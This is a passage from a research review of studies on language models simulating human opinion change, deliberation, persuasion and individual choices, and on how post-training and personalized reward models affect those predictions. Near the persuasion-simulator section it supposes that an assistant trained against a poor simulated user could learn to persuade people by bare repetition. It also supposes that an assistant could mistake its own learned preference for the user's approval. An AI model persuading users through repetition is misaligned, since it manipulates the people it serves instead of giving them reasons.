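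The researchers then repeated the discussions as "sealed monologues", in which each agent saw only its own earlier contributions. The rooms ended with almost the same split, and in five of the six models the average difference was less than half an agent per room. After comparing room by room and allowing for variation between repeated runs, the researchers estimate that hearing peers changed the final split by only 0.32 agents out of six. Most of that effect came from one question, about how to enforce environmental policy.

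The agents in the live discussions may still have responded to one another, since two different processes can lead to the same final split. But a change of side isn't evidence that another agent's argument caused it. The quality of the discussion isn't evidence either, because two language models from other companies rated the monologues at least as highly as the discussions for justification, respect and concern for the common good.

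Reminding agents of their starting positions affected whether they changed sides much more than hearing from peers did. When Jang and colleagues added one line to the first-round prompt stating which side the agent supported, far fewer agents changed sides in every model, and almost none did with GPT-6-sol (2026). In a related test on GPT-6-sol, agents argued for an assigned side before the discussion, and none switched. When the researchers hid an agent's own contributions from the prompt that asked for its final position, 47% changed sides. Hiding the contributions of a peer on the same side made no difference.

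DEBATE found a similar result when it removed the starting stance and first post from the prompt for GPT-4o mini (2024). The fall in the standard deviation of private stances grew from 0.32 to 0.59. Real participants remember what they thought before a discussion, but a model's stance depends heavily on what its prompt repeats. Developers can reduce excess convergence by restating the starting stance, but if no agent then changes its stance, the simulation no longer predicts who will be persuaded.

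### A test against a real deliberative poll

Jang and colleagues also compared their simulations with a deliberative poll that South Korea held in 2017 on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. A deliberative poll surveys a panel of citizens, gives them balanced information and time to discuss it, and surveys them again. Among panellists who chose a side, 57.0% favoured resuming construction at the start, 59.3% did after studying the materials, and 59.2% did after a three-day deliberation session.

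For each model, the researchers built 498 agents from the records of real respondents to the first survey. The poll's organizers had drawn the panel from the same pool of respondents. The researchers sampled the records to match the panel's mix of initial opinion, sex and age, and gave each agent its respondent's age, sex, province, occupation and party. They could not check the agents' later stances against those of particular people, because the organizers released individual answers only from the first survey. The comparison therefore measures error at the group level, where the total could stay steady even if people switched in opposite directions.

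The table shows the percentage in favour of resuming construction for the panel and two of the models. For the last column, the prompt restated the real answer that the agent's respondent gave in the first survey.

| | First survey | After information | After discussion | After monologue | After discussion, first answer restated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 | – | – |
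| GPT-6-luna (2026) | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 | 47.6 | 52.8 |
| Qwen-3.8-flash (2026) | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 | 48.6 | 52.8 |

The models mispredicted the panel at every stage. Initial support ranged from 29% to 89% across the six models and differed significantly from the panel's in five. Reading summaries of both sides' arguments then lowered support in five models, while the panel's rose slightly. After the simulated discussion, all six models had a majority for halting construction, the opposite of the panel's conclusion. The monologues produced final results within 9 points of the discussions' and also didn't match the panel in any model. Restating the respondents' first answers in the prompt brought the results closer to the panel's, but mostly because agents took the side the prompt gave them.

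The models' knowledge of the real outcome doesn't explain these errors. All six could identify the panel's recommendation, but giving the power plant a fictional name brought none of them more than 2 points closer to the real result.

To test peer influence directly, Jang and colleagues showed each agent an argument against its position and changed only the label for who had made it. In every model, fewer agents switched sides when the argument was labeled as coming from "another participant" than when it had no label. When it was labeled as the agent's own argument from its last turn, 81% to 93% switched. This fits the monologue results and makes strong peer influence a less likely explanation for excess convergence, at least in these models.

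The real panel's session included expert presentations, questions and moderators, while the agents read two short summaries and spoke three times each. This difference may explain some of the error in the agents' final opinions, but it can't explain their wrong starting opinions, which they gave before any information or discussion.

### When balanced arguments increase hostility

A model can also get the direction of a group's opinion change wrong. In *Before You Poll with LLMs*, Wali and Tayyab (2026) compared five models with America in One Room, a 2019 deliberative poll of 526 US voters. They based each persona on 13 facts about one participant, such as party, age and income. The models answered the survey questions with and without a balanced policy briefing, and never saw their earlier answers.

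Wali and Tayyab call it an overshoot when a model's answers shift in the same direction as people's but too far, a reversal when they shift in the opposite direction, and rigidity when they hardly shift. The clearest failures were on five questions about "those people", meaning supporters of the other party. For example, participants rated from 0 to 10 whether those people "are not thinking clearly".

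| | Average stance shift | Type of error |
|---|---|---|
| People | −0.21 | – |
| GPT-5.1 (2025) | +0.50 | Reversal |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (2025) | −1.36 | Overshoot |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | −1.04 | Overshoot |
| Llama 3.3 70B (2024) | −1.42 | Overshoot |
| DeepSeek V3 (2024) | +0.02 | Rigidity |

GPT-5.1's answers became more hostile to the other party after the briefing, while people's became less hostile. The model's answers shifted this way with Democratic, Republican and independent personas. An assistant that made the same error might advise against giving its user balanced information because it predicted that the information would make them angrier.

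The size of the overshoots is misleading, however, because the published average combines four negative statements with a favourable one, that those people have good reasons for their views. People agreed with the favourable statement 1.01 points more after deliberating, which cancels out much of their fall in hostility in the average. If that statement is scored in reverse, the shift is −0.62 for people, +0.53 for GPT-5.1 and −1.31 for Gemini. GPT-5.1 still moves in the opposite direction from people, but Gemini's shift is about twice the human one instead of more than six times.

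Wali and Tayyab then looked for the cause of the reversal by replacing the briefing with articles about pasta, gardening and chess. GPT-5.1's answers became 0.75 points less hostile, so the political content seems to have triggered the reversal. But Gemini's answers also became 0.75 points less hostile, which is more than half of its shift after the real briefing. Much of a model's apparent response to an argument may be a response to having more text in the prompt.

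In another test, the questions named a party instead of saying "those people". GPT-5.1's hostility rose by 0.24 points when the question was about the other party and fell by 1.09 when it was about the persona's own. Gemini's fell by 0.34 for the other party and rose by 0.42 for the persona's own. The researchers call this pattern "self-sycophancy", meaning the answers conform to the model's stereotype of the persona instead of following from the briefing. They acknowledge that their tests can't show how this happens inside the model.

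The wording may explain part of the results. Among Democratic and Republican personas, Gemini's shift was about −1.5 when the questions said "those people" and −0.34 when they named the party. The original questions may not have made it clear enough to the model whom they meant. For the 200 independents, it is unclear which party would count as the other one.

Another, simpler possible reason for the difference between people and GPT-5.1 is that the participants spent time in moderated groups with people they disagreed with, while the models only read the briefing. Meeting opponents may reduce hostility in a way that reading about tax policy doesn't. When Wali and Tayyab added comments from other simulated participants to the prompt, GPT-5.1's hostility rose by 0.17 points instead of 0.50, although Gemini's overshoot grew.

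### The same reversal, person by person

Each persona corresponds to a specific participant, so Wali and Tayyab could also check whether GPT-5.1 reversed individual shifts. Across 415 participants, on questions where both the person and the persona had moved, the persona moved the opposite way 52.6% of the time on average, compared with 50% for random guessing. The reversal is clear in the group average, but GPT-5.1's predictions of which way an individual would move were close to chance.

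On the questions about the other party, people's answers moved up or down by an average of 2.09 points, but the rises and falls nearly cancelled out. Some of this movement is noise. If these answers were as noisy as those in Toubia and colleagues' *Twin-2K-500*, noise alone would produce an average difference of about 1.8 points. The comparison is rough because the questions are different, but it suggests that a large part of these individual shifts may be unpredictable.

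### Restricting updates with a network of beliefs

One possible way to keep a model's stance from shifting because of something irrelevant, such as an article about pasta, is to let it shift only for a relevant reason. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulator that does this for conversations between one person and a persuader. It stores the person's beliefs in a Bayesian network, a graph whose links specify how the probability of one belief depends on others. For example, the belief that short videos reduce attention span might support the claim that social media are making people stupid.

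For a claim *C* with one supporting belief *B*, the network calculates

$$P(C) = P(C \mid B)\,P(B) + P(C \mid \text{not } B)\,(1 - P(B))$$

Suppose a claim has a probability of 0.8 if a supporting belief is true and 0.3 if it is false. If a person gives the supporting belief a probability of 0.5, the claim's probability is 0.55. An argument that raises the probability of the supporting belief to 0.7 raises the claim's probability only to 0.65. Even certainty about the supporting belief would raise it only to 0.8, unless an argument also changed how likely the claim is when the belief is true.

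GPT-5.4 mini (2026) splits each message from the persuader into separate arguments and identifies which beliefs or links each argument addresses. The simulator adjusts those parts of the network according to the argument's relevance and strength, and recalculates the rest. The language model then writes a reply that fits the new beliefs. Moore and colleagues compared this with a plain language model playing the person, and with one that had the network described in its prompt but didn't have to follow it.

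| Simulator | Replay error | Stance bias | Extra movement from repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief network | 0.1429 | 0.077 | −0.069 |
| Plain language model | 0.1454 | 0.154 | +0.076 |
| Language model with network in prompt | 0.1450 | 0.236 | +0.098 |

Replay error measures how far the simulators' predictions are from people's beliefs after a conversation, on a scale from 0 to 1. It combines errors on the main claim and on related beliefs. The test used 76 people and a single claim, and it compared each simulation with people whose starting beliefs fell into the same broad ranges rather than with a specific individual. The network's error was only 0.0025 lower than the plain model's, and the researchers call the result a pilot signal.

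When another person with similar starting beliefs was used as the predictor, the error was 0.1507, higher than for any of the simulators. Typical answers can score better than a real person's, as the item mean did earlier, so this doesn't show that the simulators understood people better than other people do.

The network did much better on stance bias, which is the difference between how far a simulator moves when somebody argues for a claim and how far it moves when somebody argues against it. In one case, the language model with the network in its prompt went from 0.01 to 0.93 in favour of letting felons vote, but when it started at 0.99 and the persuader argued against, it didn't move. The network roughly halved the plain model's bias, while describing the network in the prompt made the bias worse. However, a simulator that never moved would have no bias, so low bias doesn't prove realism,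 and the researchers don't report how large the difference is among people.

The last column shows how much further each simulator moved when the persuader only repeated that the claim was true or false, compared with when GPT-5 (2025) made real arguments. Both language models moved further in response to repetition. In one conversation about internet censorship, repetition raised the plain model's agreement from 0.03 to 0.92, while GPT-5's arguments hardly changed it. The network moved less in response to repetition than to arguments, as one would expect if a bare assertion gives little reason to revise the supporting beliefs.

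This affects which persuaders seem effective. Moore and colleagues ranked five 2026 models and the repeating persuader by how far they moved each simulator. The repeating persuader ranked second against the plain model and first against the model with the network in its prompt, but last against the belief network. A developer who trained an assistant with either language model as the simulated user could end up teaching it to repeat itself.

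Each claim needs its own network, and people may connect different beliefs to the same claim. Moore and colleagues also tested the simulator only in one-to-one conversations, so it is unknown whether the simulator would reduce excess convergence in groups.

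## Psych-201: what assistant training does to predictions of people

Almost every model in the previous sections had gone through post-training. Some of the errors these models share, such as too little variation and too much rationality, could therefore come from that training and not from the text the models first learned from. One way to find out is to compare a post-trained model's predictions with those of its base model, the version before post-training.

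Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*. They asked other researchers to contribute data from behavioural experiments and combined them into Psych-201, which has 208,021 participants and about 26 million responses. It is 3.5 times the size of Psych-101, the collection used to train Centaur. Each transcript records one person's whole session in plain text, including the instructions, what the person saw and what they did. In one experiment, participants saw words such as "seaplane" and "bunkpunk" and pressed one key if the word existed in English and another if it didn't. Others involve gambles, moral dilemmas, bargaining or learning which option gives the highest reward. Few of the experiments involve giving an opinion on a public issue.

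The models don't write answers in this test. At each point where the participant responded, the researchers read off the probability that the model gives to the actual response, based on the transcript so far. The loss is the average negative logarithm of these probabilities:

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \ln p(\text{response}_n \mid \text{transcript so far})$$

A response to which the model assigned a 70% probability adds 0.36 to the sum, and one to which it assigned 20% adds 1.61, so a lower loss is better. The base version of Qwen2.5 72B (2024) did best, with a loss of 1.557, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 21% for what the person did. That number is hard to judge alone because some experiments offer two options and others many more.

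### A small loss that grows

Binz and colleagues compared base models from the Qwen3 (2025), Llama 3 (2024) and Olmo 3 (2025) families with versions that had been trained further. In nearly every pair, the base model had the lower loss. For each experiment, they calculated Cohen's *d*, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation. The average *d* across experiments was 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions, 0.14 for those trained to reason step by step and 0.07 for those trained to process images.

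These effects are small. If the losses are roughly normally distributed, a *d* of 0.11 means that a random loss from the post-trained model would be higher than a random loss from the base model about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if post-training made no difference.

However, the gap for instruction-tuned Qwen models has grown, from 0.02 in Qwen2 and 0.04 in Qwen2.5 (both 2024) to 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5 (2026). The base models got better at predicting people over the same generations, so the gap widened because of post-training. These models all come from one developer, though, and newer base models may have improved partly because their training data contained more of the published experiments.

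The loss appeared in every type of experiment. The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior* reports average losses of 0.06 for economic games, 0.12 for reasoning and 0.18 for language experiments, based on the study's charts. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models pick up people's mental shortcuts from text, and that training for correct answers then overwrites them. This would fit the hyper-rationality of Columbia's digital twins.

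### How a modest preference removes disagreement

Reward training offers one possible mechanism. What follows is an illustration of it, not a finding of the Psych-201 study.

Developers often reward a model for good answers but penalize it for moving too far from the original model. Let π₀(*y*) be the original probability of answer *y*, π(*y*) the new one, *r*(*y*) the reward and β the strength of the penalty. The training tries to maximize

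$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the total. That is true only if *r*(*y*) − β ln(π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)) is the same for every answer, which gives

$$\pi(y) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

With two answers, training multiplies the odds of one over the other by e raised to the power of the reward gap divided by β. Suppose the original model gives two answers probabilities of 60% and 40%, the first earns 0.5 more reward, and β is 0.25. The odds start at 1.5 to 1 and rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4, to about 11 to 1. The split becomes 92% to 8%, so a modest preference for one answer has removed most of the disagreement.

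If people really divide 60 to 40, the expected loss rises from 0.67 to 1.05. But the most likely answer stays the same, so the share of correct guesses wouldn't change. Binz and colleagues therefore compared correct guesses to check whether post-trained models are simply more certain. On experiments with a fixed set of options, post-trained models also guessed correctly less often, so greater certainty can't be the whole explanation.

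The same formula can produce that result if the reward favours the less common answer. Giving the extra 0.5 to the 40% answer raises its predicted probability to 83%, and correct guesses fall from 60% to 40%. This could happen wherever people tend to do something that raters wouldn't approve of in an assistant, such as bluffing or taking a bad gamble.

Even a reward for predicting people correctly, like the one used on Hacker News stances, would exaggerate the majority. The common answer is right 60% of the time and the other answer 40%, so the common answer has an expected reward 0.2 higher. At the same β, that difference moves the model's split to 77% and 23%. Rewarding the model for the accuracy of its stated probabilities would avoid this.

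It isn't known how much of the Psych-201 loss arises this way. Developers reward models mostly for their replies to users, and a preference learned from those rewards may not carry over to predictions about participants in an experiment. Binz and colleagues also group the models by the purpose of their training rather than its stages, so they can't separate the effect of rewards from the effect of example answers.

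### When instruction tuning helps

In *SimBench*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) had 45 models predict what percentage of a group of people would choose each answer to multiple-choice questions from 20 data sets. A perfect match scores 100, and assigning the same percentage to every option scores 0. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025), scored 40.8. Among models with more than 10 billion parameters, instruction-tuned versions usually predicted better than their base models, which at first seems to contradict Psych-201. Llama 3.1 70B (2024), for example, scored 1.2 before tuning and 16.6 after it.

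The average combines gains and losses in a pattern that fits the sharpening formula. Across 13 pairs of models, tuning raised scores by up to 40 points on questions where people nearly all agreed. The benefit shrank as disagreement grew and became a loss above a normalized entropy of about 0.8, where 0 means everybody gives the same answer and 1 means people are spread evenly over the options. On a question with two options, 0.8 corresponds to a split of about 76 to 24, so tuning tends to hurt on questions as divided as the 60–40 example.

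Hu and colleagues estimate that tuning raised scores by 6.46 points through effects such as better instruction-following and lowered them by 1.74 points by making predictions less varied. These estimates depend on how they obtained the predictions. They read the base models' probabilities directly, as in Psych-201, but asked the tuned models to state percentages for the group. When they also read the tuned models' probabilities directly, those models scored far worse, often well below zero.

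This removes much of the apparent conflict. After post-training, the probability a model gives to its own next answer is a poor measure of how people's answers are distributed, but the model can still estimate that distribution when asked. The 6.46 points probably include some benefit from the change of method. Chen and colleagues' test on the General Social Survey is consistent with this, since asking for probabilities improved the match to the overall distribution.

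SimBench also includes OLMo 2 (2024–2025) at several stages of post-training, while Psych-201's published comparisons do not separate those stages. The last stage in the table adds reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

| OLMo 2 | Base | After example answers | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 2.6 | −11.4 | −19.6 | −21.4 |
| 13B | 13.8 | −20.5 | 9.4 | 9.6 |
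| 32B | 15.9 | 11.3 | 19.8 | 18.3 |

In the two larger models, predictions got worse during training on example answers, before any reward training. Preference training, which in theory leads to the same optimum as the formula above, then reversed most of the loss in the 13B model and left the 32B model better than it was before the training on example answers. This is evidence against reward training as the main cause, at least here. But a model that had only just learned to follow instructions might also be bad at stating percentages, and we can't tell from the scores whether the problem was that or a poor idea of what people think.

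### Personas that grow more alike

If post-training makes a model favour one answer, it might also make the model treat different people more alike. Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect inside the models in *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed.

The researchers wrote personas with only an age and gender, then added education, decision style and background one at a time. Each persona answered the same questions about topics such as advertising and website design. The researchers averaged the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing text, over each persona's answers, then measured the average distance between personas. Adding detail moved the personas closer together, though one would expect it to move them apart. The researchers call this "persona manifold collapse".

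| Model | Two attributes | Five attributes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, base | 4.10 | 3.17 | −23% |
| Qwen3 8B, post-trained | 7.81 | 3.60 | −54% |
| Qwen 72B, base | 9.13 | 5.97 | −35% |
| Qwen 72B, post-trained | 14.38 | 5.90 | −59% |
| Llama 3.2 90B, base | 8.23 | 5.82 | −29% |
| Llama 3.2 90B, post-trained | 14.19 | 6.43 | −55% |

Bhattacharyya and colleagues conclude that alignment training amplifies the collapse. The distance between personas did fall by a larger percentage in the post-trained models, but mainly because those models started with the simple personas much farther apart. With five attributes, they separated personas about as well as the base models or slightly better. Activations can also differ in scale between two versions of a model, so any comparison of raw distances is uncertain. The post-trained Qwen 72B was also trained to process images, unlike the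 base version, so instruction tuning isn't the only difference between them.

A comparison with real people provides somewhat better support. The researchers took pairs of demographic groups that disagreed strongly and checked whether the pairs that disagreed most among people were also farthest apart in the models' answers. On political opinions and moral dilemmas, the correlation was lower after post-training in five of six comparisons and identical in the sixth. All the correlations were weak, and the highest was 0.30, for the base version of Qwen3 8B. However, choosing only pairs that disagreed strongly narrows the range of disagreement, which tends to lower any such correlation.

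In another test, predictions of whether marketing emails would get many clicks were 70.0% accurate with simple personas and 58.6% accurate with detailed customer profiles. A language model had generated those profiles, so the extra detail wasn't evidence about any real person. In the German panel study, by contrast, the added data were people's own answers, and predictions improved.

### Is post-training the cause?

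Comparing the base and post-trained versions of one model is close to an experiment, because both share the same original training. The main alternative explanation for the post-trained models' worse predictions is the format of the test. A base model is trained to continue documents, including transcripts, while an assistant is trained on conversations with special markers around each turn. Binz and colleagues added those markers and found that the post-trained models did even worse. But their measure doesn't let reasoning models reason before the response, as they normally would.

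*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) controlled for format more thoroughly. It compared 120 pairs of base and post-trained models on 10,050 human decisions in games with several rounds, such as bargaining over money or deciding whether to trust a seller. A model won a comparison if its predictions correlated more strongly with what people did. With each model in its usual format, base models won 213 comparisons and post-trained models won 22. Base models still won five times as often when both received the same plain text, and 5.3 times as often when both received the assistant format, which the base models had never been trained on.

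These ratios count wins but don't measure their margins. In Psych-201, economic games show the smallest average loss of the domains that The Decoder lists, so a model can win almost every time by a small margin.

However, base models are harder to prompt. When Shapira and colleagues removed the structured format and asked in ordinary language, the base models put so little probability on the permitted answers that their predictions were unusable. A developer who wants a base model's better fit has to design the prompt to suit the model.

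The base models' advantage also disappeared in simpler situations. Post-trained models won the comparison 4.1 times as often as base models in games played only once, and 2.2 times as often in choices between two lotteries. They also did better in the first round of the longer games. Shapira and colleagues argue that post-training pushes predictions towards what people ought to do. This is a reasonable guess in a one-off game, where people's choices correlated 0.62 with the game's Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain by changing their own choice alone. The guess gets worse after several rounds, because people retaliate, return favours and hold grudges.

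Psych-201's transcripts contain everything a participant has done so far, often over many trials, which limits what the results can establish. Part of the base models' advantage may come from skill at continuing a pattern already in the transcript. They might lose that advantage when predicting a person's first answer to a new question, which an assistant often has to do.

Post-training can also improve a model's predictions of people. On tasks outside its training data, Centaur fitted people's choices better than its base model did (*d* = 0.28). Prediction quality seems to depend more on what post-training rewards than on whether a model has been post-trained.

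### Fitting choices and identifying people

A model can fit people's choices better, or predict them with high accuracy, without being able to tell people apart. Psych-201 scores each response separately, but its loss combines knowledge of the task, of what people usually do and of the particular person, and the researchers didn't swap participants' histories to separate the three.

The researchers tested whether a persona improves predictions. Before each transcript, they placed a short interview giving the participant's age, gender, nationality, education and, where available, diagnoses and questionnaire answers. The effect ranged from −0.02 for the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B to 0.02 for the base version of Llama 3.1 70B (both 2024). It was no larger in studies of development, where age is known to matter.

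Binz and colleagues take this as a challenge to personas in general, but a narrower reading seems safer. The models could already see what the person had done earlier in the session, which probably predicts the next response better than age or nationality does. The result shows that a few background facts add little to that record, but a persona might still help a model that has no such record.

Other evidence suggests that post-trained models may even be better at predicting individuals. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 models on economic games and personality questionnaires, with tasks such as predicting a player's next move from earlier rounds. General-purpose models predicted individuals more accurately than models trained on behavioural data, but they understated how much people vary, which the behavioural models captured better. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude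 Opus 5, both heavily post-trained and from 2026, stood out overall.

But Huang and colleagues measure individual accuracy by correct answers and average error, and as the Columbia data showed, a good guess at the typical answer does well on both. They also report that the general-purpose models were better at predicting the population mean, which could account for much of those models' lead. Outside researchers can't check how post-training changed these two models because the developers haven't released the base versions.

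The direct test would be to run base and post-trained versions of one model on data such as *Twin-2K-500* and score only the deviations from the item mean, with a person-swap test. None of the studies here did this. The average loss in Psych-201 is small, so switching to a base model would be unlikely to recover most of the person-specific signal that GPT-4.1 missed.

### One model in two roles

An assistant that predicts its user needs to be able to answer a probability puzzle correctly and also to expect that the user may get it wrong, which is a different skill. *should we train llms to be human*, a forum post on the Psych-201 findings, asks whether the drift away from human behaviour is intended, since a developer would want to remove some human habits. Removing a habit from the model's own behaviour doesn't harm the user as long as the model can still predict it in others.

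Post-training appears to blur the distinction between advising users and predicting them when the model answers in the user's place. A model trained to favour cautious investments may predict that its user wants them too, and the advice and the prediction will then seem to confirm each other. SimBench's results suggest that asking the model for percentages over several possible answers is safer than asking it to play the user, but this was tested only for groups.

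A developer could also use a separate model to make the predictions. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) reports that assistants play users poorly when prompted to, and presents UserLM-8b, a model trained on what real users wrote. Assistants performed worse in conversation with this more realistic user, so tests with a role-playing assistant had overstated their performance.

The choice matters even more if the simulated user takes part in training. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) describes training assistants by reinforcement learning against different simulators, from a role-playing model to one fine-tuned on real users' messages, and then testing the assistants with people. The researchers conclude that the choice of simulator directly shapes the resulting assistant. If the same post-trained model plays both the user and the assistant,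 a preference it acquired in post-training can be mistaken for the user's approval, and further training will then strengthen that preference.

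## Fitting a model to one user's preferences

Developers usually train assistants on the combined preferences of many people. They show people two responses to the same prompt and record which one each person prefers. A reward model, a separate model that scores responses, learns to predict these choices, and the developer then trains the assistant to write responses that score highly. Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952. If *r*(*x*, *A*) is the score of response *A* to prompt *x*, the probability that somebody prefers *A* to *B* is

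$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))\right)}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2 for *A* gives 88%.

The formula doesn't depend on who is choosing. Suppose 70% of users prefer *A* and 30% prefer *B*. The shared reward fits their choices best when *A*'s reward is higher than *B*'s by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, because the formula then gives a 70% probability of choosing *A*. *A* therefore ranks first for everyone, including the 30% who prefer *B*. Training the assistant on these scores can make its responses even more lopsided than the 70–30 split. Under the sharpening formula in the previous section, with β at 0.25, an assistant that starts equally likely to give either response ends up giving *A* 97% of the time.

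When users are evenly divided, a reward model trained on their pooled preferences can fail all of them. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives the example of one user who prefers a formal response and another who prefers a casual one. A shared reward model gives both responses about the same score, which helps neither user. In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) used a simulated maze where some users wanted a robot to go to one place and others wanted it to go to another. The pooled reward averaged the two goals, and the robot trained on it went somewhere that suited neither group.

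### When to lean on the average

It doesn't follow that a model should ignore the average. Suppose that the item mean is 50 and somebody answered 80 last month. If people's deviations vary equally on both occasions, the best linear guess at that person's answer today is

$$\hat{z} = m + \rho\,(z - m) = 50 + 0.612 \times (80 - 50) \approx 68$$

Here *m* is the item mean, *z* is the earlier answer, and ρ is the reliability, which is the correlation between people's repeated deviations (0.612 in *Twin-2K-500*). The guess is below 80 because the earlier answer is partly noise.

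A model could give the earlier deviation some other weight, *b*. The mean squared error is then *V*(1 + *b*² − 2*b*ρ), where *V* is the variance of the deviations. The typical errors below are square roots of the mean squared error when *V* is 677, as in Ahn and colleagues' data.

| Weight on the earlier deviation | Guess for someone who answered 80 | Typical error over everybody |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 26.0 points |
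| 0.2 | 56 | 23.2 points |
| 0.612 | 68 | 20.6 points |
| 1 | 80 | 22.9 points |

Repeating the earlier answer exactly is about as bad as giving it a weight of 0.2. A model that predicts 68 is using the average correctly, while one that predicts 56 gives the personal evidence too little weight.

The right weight depends on the evidence. If the person has answered 80 twice, with independent noise each time, the weight rises to 0.76 and the guess to 73. If the 80 instead came from a different question with the same mean and spread, and deviations on the two questions correlate at only 0.2, the guess should be 56. Most of what an assistant knows about its user concerns other questions, so many of its predictions should stay close to the average.

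An accurate average is therefore important. If the model puts the item mean at 60 instead of 50, the guess in the example is 72 instead of 68, so about 39% of the error in the mean carries over into the guess. With a weight of 0.2, 80% would carry over. A systematic bias like the one in Columbia's digital twins would therefore distort predictions most for users the assistant barely knows.

### Putting the user in the prompt

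The simplest way to personalize an assistant is to add the user's earlier messages, or a profile the user wrote, to the prompt. The assistant then draws its response from π(*y* | *x*, *H*) instead of π(*y* | *x*), where *H* is the added text. This needs no training, but the model has to infer which parts of *H* matter and how much. The digital twins did this poorly, since a simple regression extracted two to three times as much usable signal from the same records.

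*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) tested written profiles with PRISM, a data set in which 1,500 people from 75 countries gave feedback on responses from 21 language models. The participants also wrote instructions for how an assistant should treat them. Responses that used these instructions beat non-personalized ones in 61.9% of comparisons.

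But a language model judged the comparisons in the participants' place. Many personalization studies measure success this way, so their results depend on how well a model predicts what a particular person would choose. The studies in earlier sections found that models don't do this well.

A profile can sometimes replace preference data. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) describes a system that picks the best of 64 candidate texts using only a profile of the user's earlier content. On three data sets, it did about as well as a method that also had the user's labelled preferences. But the score measured how much the chosen text's wording overlapped with what the user wrote, and a model can reproduce a user's wording without getting the stance right, as models trained on Hacker News comments did.

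### Inferring a hidden description of the user

Much of the later work starts from variational preference learning (VPL), a method developed by Poddar and colleagues. To illustrate the idea, suppose that 70% of users prefer brief responses, 30% prefer detailed ones, and everyone picks the kind they prefer 80% of the time. A new user who picks a detailed response has a 63% chance of preferring detail. After a second such pick, the chance is 87%.

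VPL doesn't need the developer to name the types. It describes each user by a list of hidden numbers, *z*, and makes the reward depend on them:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x, z) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-(r(x,A,z) - r(x,B,z))\right)}$$

A second network, the encoder *q*, estimates *z* from a set of comparisons *C* that the user has already made. Training maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z \mid C)}\left[\ln P(\text{new choice} \mid z)\right] - D_{\text{KL}}\left(q(z \mid C)\,\|\,p(z)\right)$$

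The first term rewards correct predictions of the user's other choices. The second penalizes the encoder for moving far from *p*(*z*), the starting assumption about users in general. Like the reliability weight, this penalty is meant to let the estimate move away from the typical user only as far as the comparisons justify.

In the language tests, VPL received between two and eight comparisons per user. Poddar and colleagues first compared results for two types of simulated user, one who always chose the more helpful response and one who always chose the more honest. With Llama 2 7B (2023), a pooled reward model was 47% accurate and VPL was 76% accurate. With GPT-2 (2019), the figures were 50% and 75%. When they simulated four types of user, VPL's lead on GPT-2 fell from 25 points to 8.

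These gains show that the method can work, but not how much real users would benefit. The researchers had removed the comparisons on which all the simulated users agreed, so the pooled model could hardly do better than chance. More fundamentally, if *z* mostly sorts people into a few clusters, the model replaces the average user with the average member of a cluster. It would then be stereotyping people by groups found in the data instead of by demographics.

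*Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) presents a newer method, which adjusts part of the reward model's weights for each user, but still tests it on the simulated users in Poddar and colleagues' two-type and four-type data. Its third benchmark also simulates users, by mixing the scores of existing reward models in different proportions.

### Personal weights on shared features

Another approach assumes that users care about the same features of a response but to different degrees. The reward for user *u* is

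$$r_u(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{uk}\,\phi_k(x,y)$$

All users share the same features φ, but each has their own weights *w*. Suppose one feature measures length and another measures warmth. Response *A* scores 2 on length and 0 on warmth, and response *B* scores 0 and 1. A user with weights of 1 and 0.5 gives *A* a reward of 2 and *B* a reward of 0.5, and so prefers *A* with 82% probability. For a user who dislikes length, with weights −0.5 and 1, the probability is 12%.

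A developer can learn the features from many users' comparisons, freeze them, and then fit only a few weights for each new user. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) treats this as the standard structure in personalization research.

Shenfeld and colleagues call their version PReF. In tests with simulated users, whose preferences differed on seven attributes such as response length, it needed about a twenty-fifth as much data as training a separate reward model for each user. After 20 comparisons, PReF's responses beat the original model's 85% of the time, compared with 80% for VPL's. A language model again judged the responses.

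In another test of PReF, 28 volunteers each compared two responses to each of 30 prompts. PReF fitted each volunteer's weights to their first 15 choices. For the remaining 15 prompts, the volunteers chose between a response from GPT-4o (2024) and a version personalized with those weights. They preferred the personalized version 67% of the time (95% confidence interval: 57% to 77%).

This is better evidence than a simulated win rate, because real people made the choices. But the volunteers compared the fitted responses with GPT-4o's ordinary ones, not with responses adjusted to the group's average preferences. If most of them liked more detail, for example, adding detail for everyone would also have won most of the comparisons. A person-swap test, in which each volunteer saw responses fitted to somebody else, would show whether the fitted responses won because they matched individual preferences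 or because they matched preferences most volunteers shared.

### A gain that disappeared

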